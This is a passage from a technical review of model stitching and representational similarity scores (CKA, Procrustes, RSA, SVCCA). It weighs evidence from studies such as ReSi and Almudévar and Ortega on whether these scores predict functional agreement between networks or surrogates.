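Two groups took up the method independently in 2021. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They could stitch the two networks of a pair together at any layer, losing at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. This held for several convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

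Bansal and colleagues also compared a network trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images with one whose layers had learned from unlabelled images. CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. They conclude that the two representations differ mostly in directions that don't matter for classification. For example, they note that adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original layer, but a stitch can give the extra neurons zero weight.

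Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, whereas CKA can only show that they differ. Stitching the first layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 improved the latter. CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images was close to zero at some layers.

A powerful enough map could do the classification itself, so Bansal and colleagues ran a control in which the front part was an untrained network. The penalty was high at later layers but low at the first few. A successful stitch at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the two networks have learned the same thing. When they retrained the whole back part instead of a small map, they could no longer tell a trained front part from an untrained one by the result.

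In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched together pairs of convolutional networks with different starting weights, using three architectures, and called the results "Frankenstein networks". On ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, stitching at most layers produced a network almost as accurate as the original. The worst stitch, after the first convolution, still reached 80% of the original's accuracy.

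While a stitch was training, CKA between the translated activations and B's own activations fell even as the joined network's predictions improved. In another test, a network was stitched to itself with a map that initially changed nothing, and the map was then trained to lower CKA without harming the predictions. CKA dropped below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. For comparison, stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

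These experiments show that a stitched network can perform well without a high CKA. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that it can also perform poorly with a high CKA, because CKA ignores rotations that the back part of the network can't undo.

### What to train the map on

Researchers train the map in three main ways, which can give very different answers.

| Method | What the joined network or map should reproduce | Uses labels | Uses B's back part during fitting |
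|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, hard labels | the correct answers | yes | yes |
| Task-loss matching, soft labels | B's output probabilities | no | yes |
| Direct matching | B's activations | no | no |

Direct matching minimises the average of ‖T(s(x)) − h(x)‖², which is ordinary linear regression and has an exact solution. One can then report the remaining error as an internal score or run the back part and measure the outputs.

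Csiszárik and colleagues mostly used soft labels and found that hard labels gave very similar results. Direct matching did clearly worse than both, because although it worked well at many layers, the joined network's accuracy collapsed at several others.

The gap was also clear when they limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 independent directions. Direct matching has to keep the directions with the most variance, while task-loss matching can keep those that g uses. In the earlier example with two activations, a map limited to one direction would keep the large activation a under direct matching and the decisive activation b under task-loss matching.

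So far this favours task-loss matching, but its freedom to ignore B's activations is also its main weakness.

### Stitches that work too well

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network to every block of every other. They found that a late layer could be stitched to almost any earlier layer with high accuracy, although they had expected each layer to match one or two layers at a similar depth.

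They offer two explanations. Late layers may keep more detail about the image than people assume, or at least all the information about its class, which is enough. Or the map may produce activations that are quite unlike the ones B normally computes but that g still classifies correctly. They call the second explanation the "hacking" hypothesis.

To test the hypothesis, Hernandez and colleagues compared the activations from task-loss stitches with those B normally produces, using direct matching as a baseline. If the hypothesis were true, they expected the task-loss activations to be orders of magnitude further from B's than the baseline activations were. The task-loss activations were usually further away, but not by as much or as consistently as expected, so the researchers left the question open.

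Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10 and gave each similarity measure two basic tests: whether it rates each layer as most similar to itself within one network, and whether it rates each layer as most similar to the one in the same position in another network with the same architecture.

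| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by remaining error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
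| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The ResNets had 8 blocks and the transformers 12, so random guessing would be right 12.5% and 8.3% of the time. Every measure did poorly at matching layers between transformers. But only task-loss matching failed the test within a single network, where it often gave a layer a higher similarity to some other layer than to itself. It failed even though training began from the direct-matching solution, which is already perfect when both layers are the same.

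Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unfamiliar ones. In most cases, the detector could almost perfectly separate activations produced by task-loss stitches from normal ones, even when the joined network was highly accurate. This sometimes happened when they stitched a layer to itself. With direct matching, stitches that gave high accuracy also produced normal-looking activations.

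They prefer direct matching for this reason, and because it did well in tests based on the work of Ding and colleagues. These tests train a new linear classifier on each representation, then check whether a similarity measure ranks pairs of representations in the same order as the difference in their classifiers' accuracy. Across twelve combinations of test, dataset and architecture, the rank correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 for directly matched stitches scored by accuracy, and from 0.63 to 0.99 for linear CKA. As in the BERT experiment, the similarity scores are compared with the accuracy of newly trained classifiers, not with the networks' own outputs.

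If an unfamiliar activation differs from the normal one only in directions that g ignores, the outputs don't change and the detector raises a false alarm. Like reconstruction error, direct matching counts errors in those directions, so a failed direct match doesn't prove that B couldn't use A's activations. A failed task-loss match is better evidence that it couldn't, as Balogh and Jelasity acknowledge, although training could also have failed to find a good map.

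### Stitching colour, noise and birdsong

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) tested stitching on networks known to rely on different information. One network classified handwritten digits in greyscale images, and another classified plain patches of colour. The researchers stitched the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network, and trained and tested the map between them on colour patches. The joined network classified every patch correctly, while the digit network classified 99% of digits correctly.

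Stitching can produce high accuracy even without a trained front part. In one test, ten clusters of random vectors, one per class, were fed through a stitch into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the stitch at the later layers, the joined network put 100% of the vectors in the right class, whereas the same ResNet-50 classifies 76% of real ImageNet photographs correctly. In a third test, the front of an ImageNet network was stitched to the back of a network trained to recognise birdsong. With the stitch at the last layer, the joined network sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on birdsong.

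Smith and colleagues think this works because the activations form well-separated clusters. A linear map can send ten linearly independent cluster centres to any ten points, including ten that g assigns to ten different classes. It can do this regardless of what made the clusters different. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added enough noise to blur the clusters together, which supports their explanation.

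In their most useful test for our purposes, they stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the map on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers, the joined network learned the shifted labels about as well as the original had learned the true ones. If each is 99% accurate on its own labels, the two networks can give the same answer on at most 2% of images. The stitch looked successful even though the joined network disagreed with the original on almost every image.

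Soft labels, which train the joined network to reproduce the original's answers, would rule out the artificial case of shifted labels, but they don't solve the broader problem. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class. Without the pixel, the classifier did barely better than guessing. They stitched its front to the back of a normal classifier and compared the joined network's class probabilities, rather than its accuracy, with the normal classifier's for each image. On images with the pixel, agreement was high at the deeper layers whether they used hard labels, soft labels or direct matching.

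Direct matching can also be misled when two different cues always occur together. In these images, anything that predicts the class also predicts much of the normal network's activations at deep layers, because images of one class have similar activations there.

To separate the cues, Athanasiadis and colleagues changed the images used to train the map:

1. Take a real image x and a second image made of random noise.
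2. Adjust the second image until the front network's activations for it are almost the same as for x.
3. Train the map on the adjusted images, with the back network's own response to each of them as the target.
4. Test the joined network on real images.

The front network responds to each adjusted image as it would to the real one. If the back network does too, the targets barely change and the map should still work. If the back network relies on something the adjustment left out, its response changes and the map learns the wrong translation. With this method, agreement for the classifier trained on marked images quickly fell to chance under both soft labels and direct matching. Training on hard labels can't reveal the difference, because each adjusted image keeps the real image's label.

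This test is strict because most adjusted images look nothing like real ones. Two networks could respond differently to them and still agree on every photograph, so failing the test is not evidence that their outputs differ on ordinary data. Passing it is better evidence that the networks rely on the same image features. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for functional similarity to check any of these methods against, and that they studied only image classifiers.

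### The stitching penalty as missing information

Almudévar and Ortega use the theory of *usable information* to give the stitching penalty a precise meaning. Here, a representation's usable information is how much it lowers the prediction loss for a chosen family of predictors. The amount depends on the predictors, just as an encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text but only a reader with the key can use it.

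Suppose that every predictor in the family consists of B's back part g, applied either to B's own activations or to A's activations after one of the permitted stitches. Let L_B be B's loss on the correct answers and L_AB the lowest loss that any permitted stitch can reach. A predictor with access to both sets of activations could use whichever gave the lower loss, so its loss would be min(L_AB, L_B). The usable information that B's activations add to A's is the resulting reduction in loss:

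L_AB − min(L_AB, L_B) = max(0, L_AB − L_B).

If B's loss is 0.30 nats and the best stitch reaches 0.36, B's activations contain 0.06 nats of usable information about the answer that the permitted stitches can't get from A's. This difference is the stitching penalty, measured in loss and set to zero when the stitch does better than B. Training might not find the best stitch, so a measured penalty can overstate the missing information.

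A penalty of zero shows that A's activations contain the information B's later layers use, but A's later layers might use information that B's activations lack. Almudévar and Ortega therefore train a stitch in each direction, divide each joined network's accuracy by the accuracy of the network that supplied its later layers, and take the lower ratio as the score.

A single layer of a network shows why stitching should be tested in both directions. A sufficiently powerful stitch can always map the layer's input to its output, because the layer itself does so. A stitch in the reverse direction may not exist, because the layer may have discarded information. Yet Hernandez and colleagues found that stitches from late layers to early ones worked and the reverse often failed. This is compatible with the single-layer example. Early-to-late stitches can fail because a linear map can't compute what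 several skipped layers compute, and late-to-early stitches can work because a late layer can discard much of the information about an image while keeping its class. Which direction fails therefore depends on the permitted maps and on the task.

Almudévar and Ortega tested their framework on 58 trained vision models with 14 architectures, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. They compared convolutional networks only with each other and MLPs only with each other, and included no transformers. The two directions often gave similar results but differed considerably for many pairs.

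They also tested how the score depends on the task. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. With the same front parts used for both tasks, functional similarity was almost always at least as high on the 20 broad classes as on the 100 narrow ones. This fits their theory, since a network can lose the difference between two kinds of tree and still recognise a tree. The most demanding task would be to reconstruct the entire input, and they define representational similarity as functional similarity on that task.

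### CKA, RSA and SVCCA against a fitted map

To measure representational similarity, Almudévar and Ortega fit a map from one layer's activations to the other's and compute the share of variance it explains (1 minus the FVU). They do this in both directions and keep the lower value. The map may be limited to rotations and reflections, may also rescale all activations by the same factor, or may be any linear map with a shift. Each option allows more maps than the one before, so the score can only rise or stay the same.

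They then compared the version with rotation and rescaling with three standard similarity scores. It explained most of the variation in CKA (R² = 0.937) and RSA (0.912), but less of the variation in SVCCA (0.650). They suggest that SVCCA differs because it discards low-variance directions completely.

These figures compare two internal scores. An R² of 0.937 means that CKA is a good substitute for fitting a rotation and measuring the remaining error, but it doesn't show how well either score predicts the accuracy of a stitched network, let alone agreement between outputs. The figures also cover only MLPs, which account for 2,205 of the 12,459 layer pairs.

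### Sufficient but not necessary?

Almudévar and Ortega's main claim is that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. To test it, they counted a pair of layers as functionally similar if its accuracy ratio was above 0.95. As the representational score approached 1, so did the proportion of pairs that met this threshold. Many pairs with low scores also met it.

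The second part of the claim is well supported. Two networks can discard different irrelevant details, such as the background in one and the lighting in the other, and keep the same information about the class. But the stitches were trained on the correct labels, so the objections of Balogh and Jelasity and of Smith and colleagues apply. A high ratio shows that both layers contain enough information for the task, but it doesn't show that the two networks process that information in the same way.

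The first part matters more to someone who has only an internal score. To prove it, suppose a permitted map T turns A's activations into B's exactly, so that T(s(x)) = h(x) for every input x. Then g(T(s(x))) = g(h(x)), so the joined network gives the same outputs as B. The same argument works in reverse with the inverse map.

This proof applies only to a perfect map, which real networks don't have. If the map leaves even a small error, we have only the Lipschitz bound from the section on reconstruction error, whose constant can be enormous. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, of which CKA is the centred version, can be used to bound a stitched model's error on new data. But this bound is on average error, so it doesn't guarantee agreement on each input.

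A surrogate can have a nearly perfect representational score and still disagree with the original on many inputs, even after stitching. In the two-activation example, Surrogate A scores 0.99 because the best linear map from it to the original explains 100/101 of the variance and the map in the other direction is perfect. But Surrogate A has lost the decisive activation b, so no stitch of any kind can match the original on more than half of the inputs.

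One likely reason almost all the real pairs with scores near 1 passed is that these networks were all trained to classify images. Such training tends to give the differences between classes a large share of the variance at later layers, so a map that explains nearly all the variance would preserve those differences. The result is useful evidence about pairs of ordinary classifiers, but weaker evidence about a surrogate trained to reconstruct activations, whose errors may be concentrated in low-variance directions that matter.

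The pass mark is also lenient. If B is 90% accurate, the joined network can pass with 85.5% accuracy, and the two networks could then disagree on up to 24.5% of images.

Using B's own output probabilities as the answers to predict makes the framework measure agreement. The increase in loss then equals the KL divergence, which training on soft labels minimises. Almudévar and Ortega's appendix includes such training as an option, but by default they train their stitches on the correct labels, and their score is a ratio of accuracies.

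### Stitching a surrogate to its original

Suppose we use a linear map to stitch a student's early layers to its teacher's later layers, and the stitched network gives nearly the same outputs as the teacher on new inputs. This shows that the student's layer at the stitch contains the information the teacher's later layers need for those inputs, in a form a linear map can extract. The student's own outputs may still differ from the teacher's, because the stitched network doesn't use the student's later layers. Checking whether they agree requires running the full student, since even a badly damaged final layer in the student wouldn't change the stitching result.

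Stitching is more useful for finding *where* two networks differ. If a student disagrees with its teacher but its middle layer stitches well to the teacher's later layers, the information was still there at the student's middle layer, and the problem is probably in the student's later layers. Stitching the teacher's early layers to the student's later layers can help check this.

The trained map can also hide errors in the surrogate. If a surrogate's activations are half the correct size, a map that doubles them will restore the original's outputs exactly. More generally, if ĥ(x) = Mh(x) for some invertible matrix M, the map can remove the error by applying M⁻¹. A surrogate could therefore get a perfect stitching score and still badly disrupt the original when spliced in without the map.

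Some of the surrogates in earlier sections include a stitch. Karvonen added a linear correction after an SAE, and Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a correction for their pruned neurons. Adding a stitch is fine as long as it counts as part of the surrogate. The improvement comes from the surrogate and the stitch together, so it can't support an interpretation of the surrogate alone.

Stitching a student to its teacher requires a map, and how the map is fitted affects what the result means. I would start by fitting it with direct matching, then run the teacher's back part on the mapped activations and measure KL divergence on new inputs. A low divergence is good evidence that the activations correspond on data like the test set, because the map was not fitted to the teacher's outputs. If the divergence is high, a second map trained on soft labels can show whether the teacher's back part can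 use the student's activations. Stitching an untrained network in the same way shows how much of the result comes from the map.

An SAE or transcoder already uses the original network's coordinates, so it doesn't need a map. Setting T(s) = s gives g(ĥ(x)), which is splicing. Bansal and colleagues call this "direct plugging in" and reject it for separately trained networks because it fails even if the networks differ only in the order of their neurons. When Csiszárik and colleagues joined two separately trained networks without a map, the average cross-entropy was 4.69 nats for ResNet-20 and 6.99 for a ten-layer network, compared with 2.30 for assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

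## Tests of whether the scores track behaviour across many networks

None of the internal scores guarantees that two networks give similar outputs, but a score can still be informative. If pairs of real networks with a higher CKA usually behave more alike, a high CKA is some evidence that a new pair behaves alike. Several research groups have tested whether this pattern holds across collections of networks.

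### The common design

Ding and colleagues laid out a procedure that later studies follow with small changes:

1. Collect networks, or layers of networks, that differ in some respect, such as their random starting weights.
2. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as accuracy on a test.
3. For each pair, compute the internal score and the difference in behaviour.
4. Rank the pairs by how much they differ internally, rank them again by how differently they behave, and correlate the two rankings.

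The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the figures below, a positive correlation always means that pairs with more similar internals tend to behave more alike.

Such a correlation can show which score is the better guide for a certain kind of network, but not how often a particular surrogate's outputs match the original's. Suppose three pairs of networks have CKAs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and agree on 60%, 70% and 80% of inputs. The rank correlation is 1, but it would also be 1 if the pairs agreed on 10%, 11% and 12%. The result also applies only to pairs like those in the collection, because a surrogate trained to reconstruct activations may fail in ways that two independently trained classifiers do not.

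The number of pairs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network belongs to nine of them, so one unusual network affects a fifth of the data. Even with 45 independent pairs and no real relationship, chance would often produce correlations of 0.2, positive or negative.

### Different seeds, layers and deleted components

Ding and colleagues tested Procrustes distance, linear CKA and PWCCA on BERT language models and ResNet-14 image classifiers. They compared every representation with a single reference, the most accurate one. Some tests measured behaviour with a probe, a new linear classifier trained on a layer's activations. Others used the whole network's accuracy on unusual data. The table gives Spearman correlations.

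| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | probe, matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | network accuracy, misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | network accuracy, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
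| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | network accuracy, numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | network accuracy, corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

A "seed" fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. There are no PWCCA figures for the image networks because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

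The strongest correlations come from comparing layers at different depths. Early and late layers have very different activations, and a probe can decode different information from them, so a score can correlate well just by distinguishing early layers from late ones. PWCCA does worst on this test because it is very sensitive to the random seed. In one comparison of two BERT models, it rated layer 7 of one model as further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model.

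CKA performs worst when Ding and colleagues delete principal components, as expected, since it is insensitive to small components. Procrustes distance always performs close to the best measure, and they suggest that it does well because its weighting of components lies between those of CKA and CCA.

The results are much weaker for the accuracy of whole networks. The strongest comes from 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentences whose overlapping words suggest the wrong answer, their accuracies ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Internal distances measured on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, the correlations were small or close to zero. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracies varied less among these networks, and that two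 sources of randomness may be harder to account for than one. They propose these cases as a challenge for new scores.

A newer experiment compared groups of networks instead of ranking pairs, and found a similar gap. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) describes training two groups of handwritten-digit classifiers, with a term added to the training objective to change how the neurons were organised. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes-based score showed no statistically significant change, although the groups differed significantly in how well they handled unfamiliar data.

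### Removing groups of neurons

A probe measures what information is available in a layer, but the rest of the network may use only some of it. To distinguish available information from used information, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated (disabled) groups of neurons in a trained network. They then tested how well each similarity score tracked the change in what a linear decoder could extract and the change in the network's own performance.

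Every score tested was more sensitive to the change in decodable information than to the change in performance. Procrustes distance and CKA beat regularised versions of CCA on average, but their advantage was smaller for performance.

This study is the closest to splicing, because a layer with some neurons disabled is a crude surrogate for the intact layer, and the original network's later layers receive its output. The result also fits the theorem of Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams that CKA and CCA measure average agreement between linear decoders. Scores that average over decoders should therefore track decodability better than they track the one computation the later layers perform.

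*Much Easier Said than Done* (Hayne, 2022), an earlier ablation study of four image classifiers including AlexNet and ResNet101, reports only a weak relationship between the neurons that probes identify as important and those whose removal harms the network. A combination of a neuron's selectivity and its average activity predicted the damage better.

### ReSi: 24 scores and six tests

The widest comparison is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which benchmarks 24 similarity scores across 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images.

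Two of its six tests are "grounded by prediction". Both correlate internal scores with behavioural differences between networks that differ only in their training seed. The first measures behavioural difference by the gap in accuracy. The second compares the networks' outputs on each input, using either top-1 disagreement or Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence), and is the closest in this literature to a direct test of functional agreement.

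The table gives the benchmark's example results for GraphSAGE on graph node classification, BERT on film reviews, and ResNet18 on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. "Outputs" refers to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Score | GraphSAGE: accuracy | GraphSAGE: outputs | BERT: accuracy | BERT: outputs | ResNet18: accuracy | ResNet18: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
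| Procrustes, centred and scaled | 0.28 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Procrustes, centred only | −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| RSA | 0.32 | 0.63 | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| SVCCA | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | 0.17 | 0.48 | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.36 |

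Jaccard similarity finds each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and measures how far the two sets overlap.

Most of the correlations with outputs are positive, so the scores carry some information about functional agreement. But the correlations are moderate at best, even though the benchmark uses the last hidden layer, where only the final classifier separates the activations from the outputs. A score computed at an earlier layer can miss more of the computation that produces the outputs.

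The other four tests are "grounded by design". In three of them, the researchers train groups of networks in different ways and check whether a score rates networks in the same group as more alike than networks in different groups. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an added shortcut predicts the label, or how much the training data has been altered to make the network robust. The remaining test checks whether layers further apart within one network get lower similarity scores.

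The shortcut test matters most for surrogates, because networks that rely on different features can agree on ordinary data and then disagree when the shortcut fails. CKA separated the ResNet18 groups perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00. On BERT, its area was only 0.38, and the best of the 24 similarity scores reached 0.64.

No score ranked first on text, images and graphs alike. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend distance correlation for text, Jaccard similarity for images and RSA for graphs to readers who care most about differences in outputs. Distance correlation resembles CKA but compares tables of distances between inputs.

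### Combining several layers

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (May 2026) used the same benchmark to test scores that compare several layers at once. Their method turns each layer's table of similarities between inputs into probabilities for a random walk, in which steps between similar inputs are more likely. It multiplies the tables for several layers of a network, so two inputs count as close only if a likely path connects them through all those layers. It then applies CKA or distance correlation to the two networks' combined tables. The method is called alternating diffusion, and the resulting scores are AD-CKA and AD-DistCorr.

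On SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, AD-DistCorr had a correlation of 0.74 with differences in outputs, compared with 0.57 for ordinary distance correlation and 0.52 for CKA. On BERT, AD-CKA raised the correlation with accuracy gaps from −0.06 to 0.43 but lowered the correlation with output differences from 0.48 to 0.40. On both ResNets in the study, AD-CKA tracked accuracy gaps less well than ordinary CKA did.

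AD-CKA also made progress on Ding and colleagues' challenge set, with correlations of 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers. The AD-CKA paper's table appears to swap the labels of its two correlation coefficients, because its figures for the older scores match those originally reported only if the labels are reversed. The 0.41 and 0.20 are therefore probably Spearman correlations, which can be compared with CKA's 0.23 and 0.12 in the table above.

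These gains depend on the choice of layers. On the language models, layers spread through the whole network worked best for predicting accuracy gaps, and the deepest layers for predicting output differences. Someone with a new surrogate would need behavioural data to know which layers to choose, and having that data would reduce the need for the score.

### Wider collections of vision models

Similarity scores correlate more strongly with behaviour when the networks differ more. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets, including convolutional networks, transformers and untrained versions with random weights. To measure behaviour, the researchers trained a linear readout on each model's activations and compared the readouts in several ways, from their full output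 vectors to which images they got right.

| Internal score | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity measures how well a regression can predict one network's activations from the other's. Neuroscientists often use it to compare networks with brains. Bo and colleagues think it does poorly because regression is too flexible, and they note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones.

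*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives a cleaner demonstration in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. Many different weight settings compute the same function in such a network. The paper compares networks that compute the same function with networks that compute different ones. Linear predictivity depended mostly on the type of weight setting, and much less on whether the functions matched.

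Bo and colleagues also found that the behavioural measures agreed with one another more closely (average correlation 0.85) than the internal scores did (0.58). The choice of internal score therefore affects the conclusion more than the choice among these behavioural measures does.

In *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared CKA with the accuracy gap for pairs drawn from 64 vision models. On datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, pairs with higher CKA had clearly smaller accuracy gaps. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of subject, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA.

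The most favourable evidence for CKA comes from a different kind of behaviour, picking the odd one out of three images. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested vision models on this task and reports a high correlation between two models' CKA and how often they picked the same image. Almost every pair of models followed this pattern.

But the researchers in this test work out a model's choice from its activations, not from its output. They compute the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair of images, find the most similar pair and take the remaining image as the choice. CKA compares nearly the same table of similarities, so the two measures are bound to be related. If the activations come from a layer before the output, replacing everything after that layer would leave both the CKA and the choices unchanged, however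 much the model's classifications changed. The result confirms that CKA reflects which inputs a network treats as similar, but it is weak evidence about functional agreement.

Even on this task, systems can make similar choices without having similar representations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports that people and a network agreed on a sizeable fraction of choices despite strong differences in their representations.

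### Why the studies rank the scores differently

Part of the disagreement comes from using accuracy as the measure of behaviour. In ReSi, CKA scores on BERT correlate at −0.06 with accuracy gaps and 0.48 with output differences, for the same networks and activations. Two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes, and a score that detects this looks wrong when judged against their accuracy gap of zero.

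Ding and colleagues reduced this problem by using the most accurate representation as the reference. A less accurate network must differ from it on at least some inputs, whereas two weak networks may have the same accuracy but otherwise be very different. ReSi's accuracy test is harder because it compares all pairs, including pairs of weak networks. The correlations with outputs are the relevant ones for judging a surrogate.

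Untrained networks also have a large effect. Bo and colleagues measured how well each score separated trained from untrained models, using d′, the difference between the group averages divided by the spread within groups. Procrustes distance had an average d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Behavioural measures also separated the two groups clearly. The three scores that best separated trained from untrained models also correlated best with behaviour.

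This could account for much of the correlation. If four of the 19 models were untrained, for example, 60 of the 171 pairs would combine a trained model with an untrained one. Those pairs would have low similarity and large behavioural differences, which would produce a positive correlation even if the score did not track behaviour among pairs of trained models. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly coarse distinctions of this kind. One remedy is to compute the correlation within each group as well as between groups, as *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* does for networks trained on different datasets.

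A score that separates architectures well may not track behaviour. Soft matching, a score that matches individual neurons, was the best at telling convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61, while the best behavioural measure reached only 0.61. A benchmark based on recognising architectures can therefore favour scores that are sensitive to differences with little effect on behaviour. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combines several scores into one, which recovers how models were built and trained more clearly than any single score. What we can learn from this result is limited because the benchmark doesn't measure agreement between outputs.

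The choice of layer also matters. Ding and colleagues averaged over every layer in several tests, ReSi used the last hidden layer, and Bo and colleagues used mainly the layer before the output. A score may track behaviour well next to the output but poorly in the middle of the network, where an SAE usually sits.

Finally, small choices in preparing the activations can reverse a result. The two versions of Procrustes distance in the ReSi table differ only in whether the researchers first rescale each network's activations to the same overall size. The correlation between Procrustes distance and differences in GraphSAGE's outputs is 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it.

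### Pairs that already score above 0.95

Surrogates trained to reconstruct activations often score near the top of the scale. If a surrogate reproduces a layer's largest principal components exactly and drops the rest, its linear CKA with the original is at least √(1 − FVU), so an FVU of 0.05 means a CKA of at least 0.97. A correlation measured over pairs with CKAs from 0.2 to 1 may be a poor guide to differences within such a narrow band.

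The invented data below show how this happens. Each of the 12 pairs of networks has a CKA and a top-1 agreement.

| CKA, six pairs below 0.95 | Agreement | CKA, six pairs above 0.95 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 35% | 0.955 | 93% |
| 0.35 | 42% | 0.960 | 85% |
| 0.50 | 55% | 0.970 | 96% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 0.975 | 84% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 0.985 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.990 | 88% |

Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between CKA and agreement is 0.87. Among the six pairs with CKA above 0.95, it is −0.03. Someone who chose among those six by CKA would pick the pair at 0.990, whose networks agree on 88% of inputs, over the pair at 0.970, whose networks agree on 96%.

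Statisticians call this restriction of range, and a simple formula describes it for ordinary (Pearson) correlations. Suppose agreement rises in a straight line with the score, with the same amount of random scatter everywhere. Let r be the correlation over the full range, and let u be the spread of scores in the narrow band divided by their spread over the full range. The correlation within the band is then

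ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.70, the highest correlation in Bo and colleagues' study, and u = 0.1, this gives a correlation of about 0.10. The underlying relationship is the same within the band, but the differences in score are too small compared with the scatter for it to show clearly.

Published results are consistent with this. Ding and colleagues report correlations for BERT of 0.76 to 0.91 when layers at different depths are compared, 0.46 to 0.57 when only the fine-tuning seed differs, and 0.24 or less when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds differ. The measure of behaviour also changes from probes to whole networks, so this isn't a clean test.

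High scores can also fail to distinguish a copy from a different network. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared several known networks with a target network, using a sample of 3,000 of the target's neurons. Some networks with a different architecture had a CKA close to that of the matching network, even in a case where the matching network had the same weights as the target. *Dogs aren't Cars* offers a reason why different networks may get similar scores. When the test images cover many categories, the differences between categories dominate CKA, and any competent classifier represents those differences.

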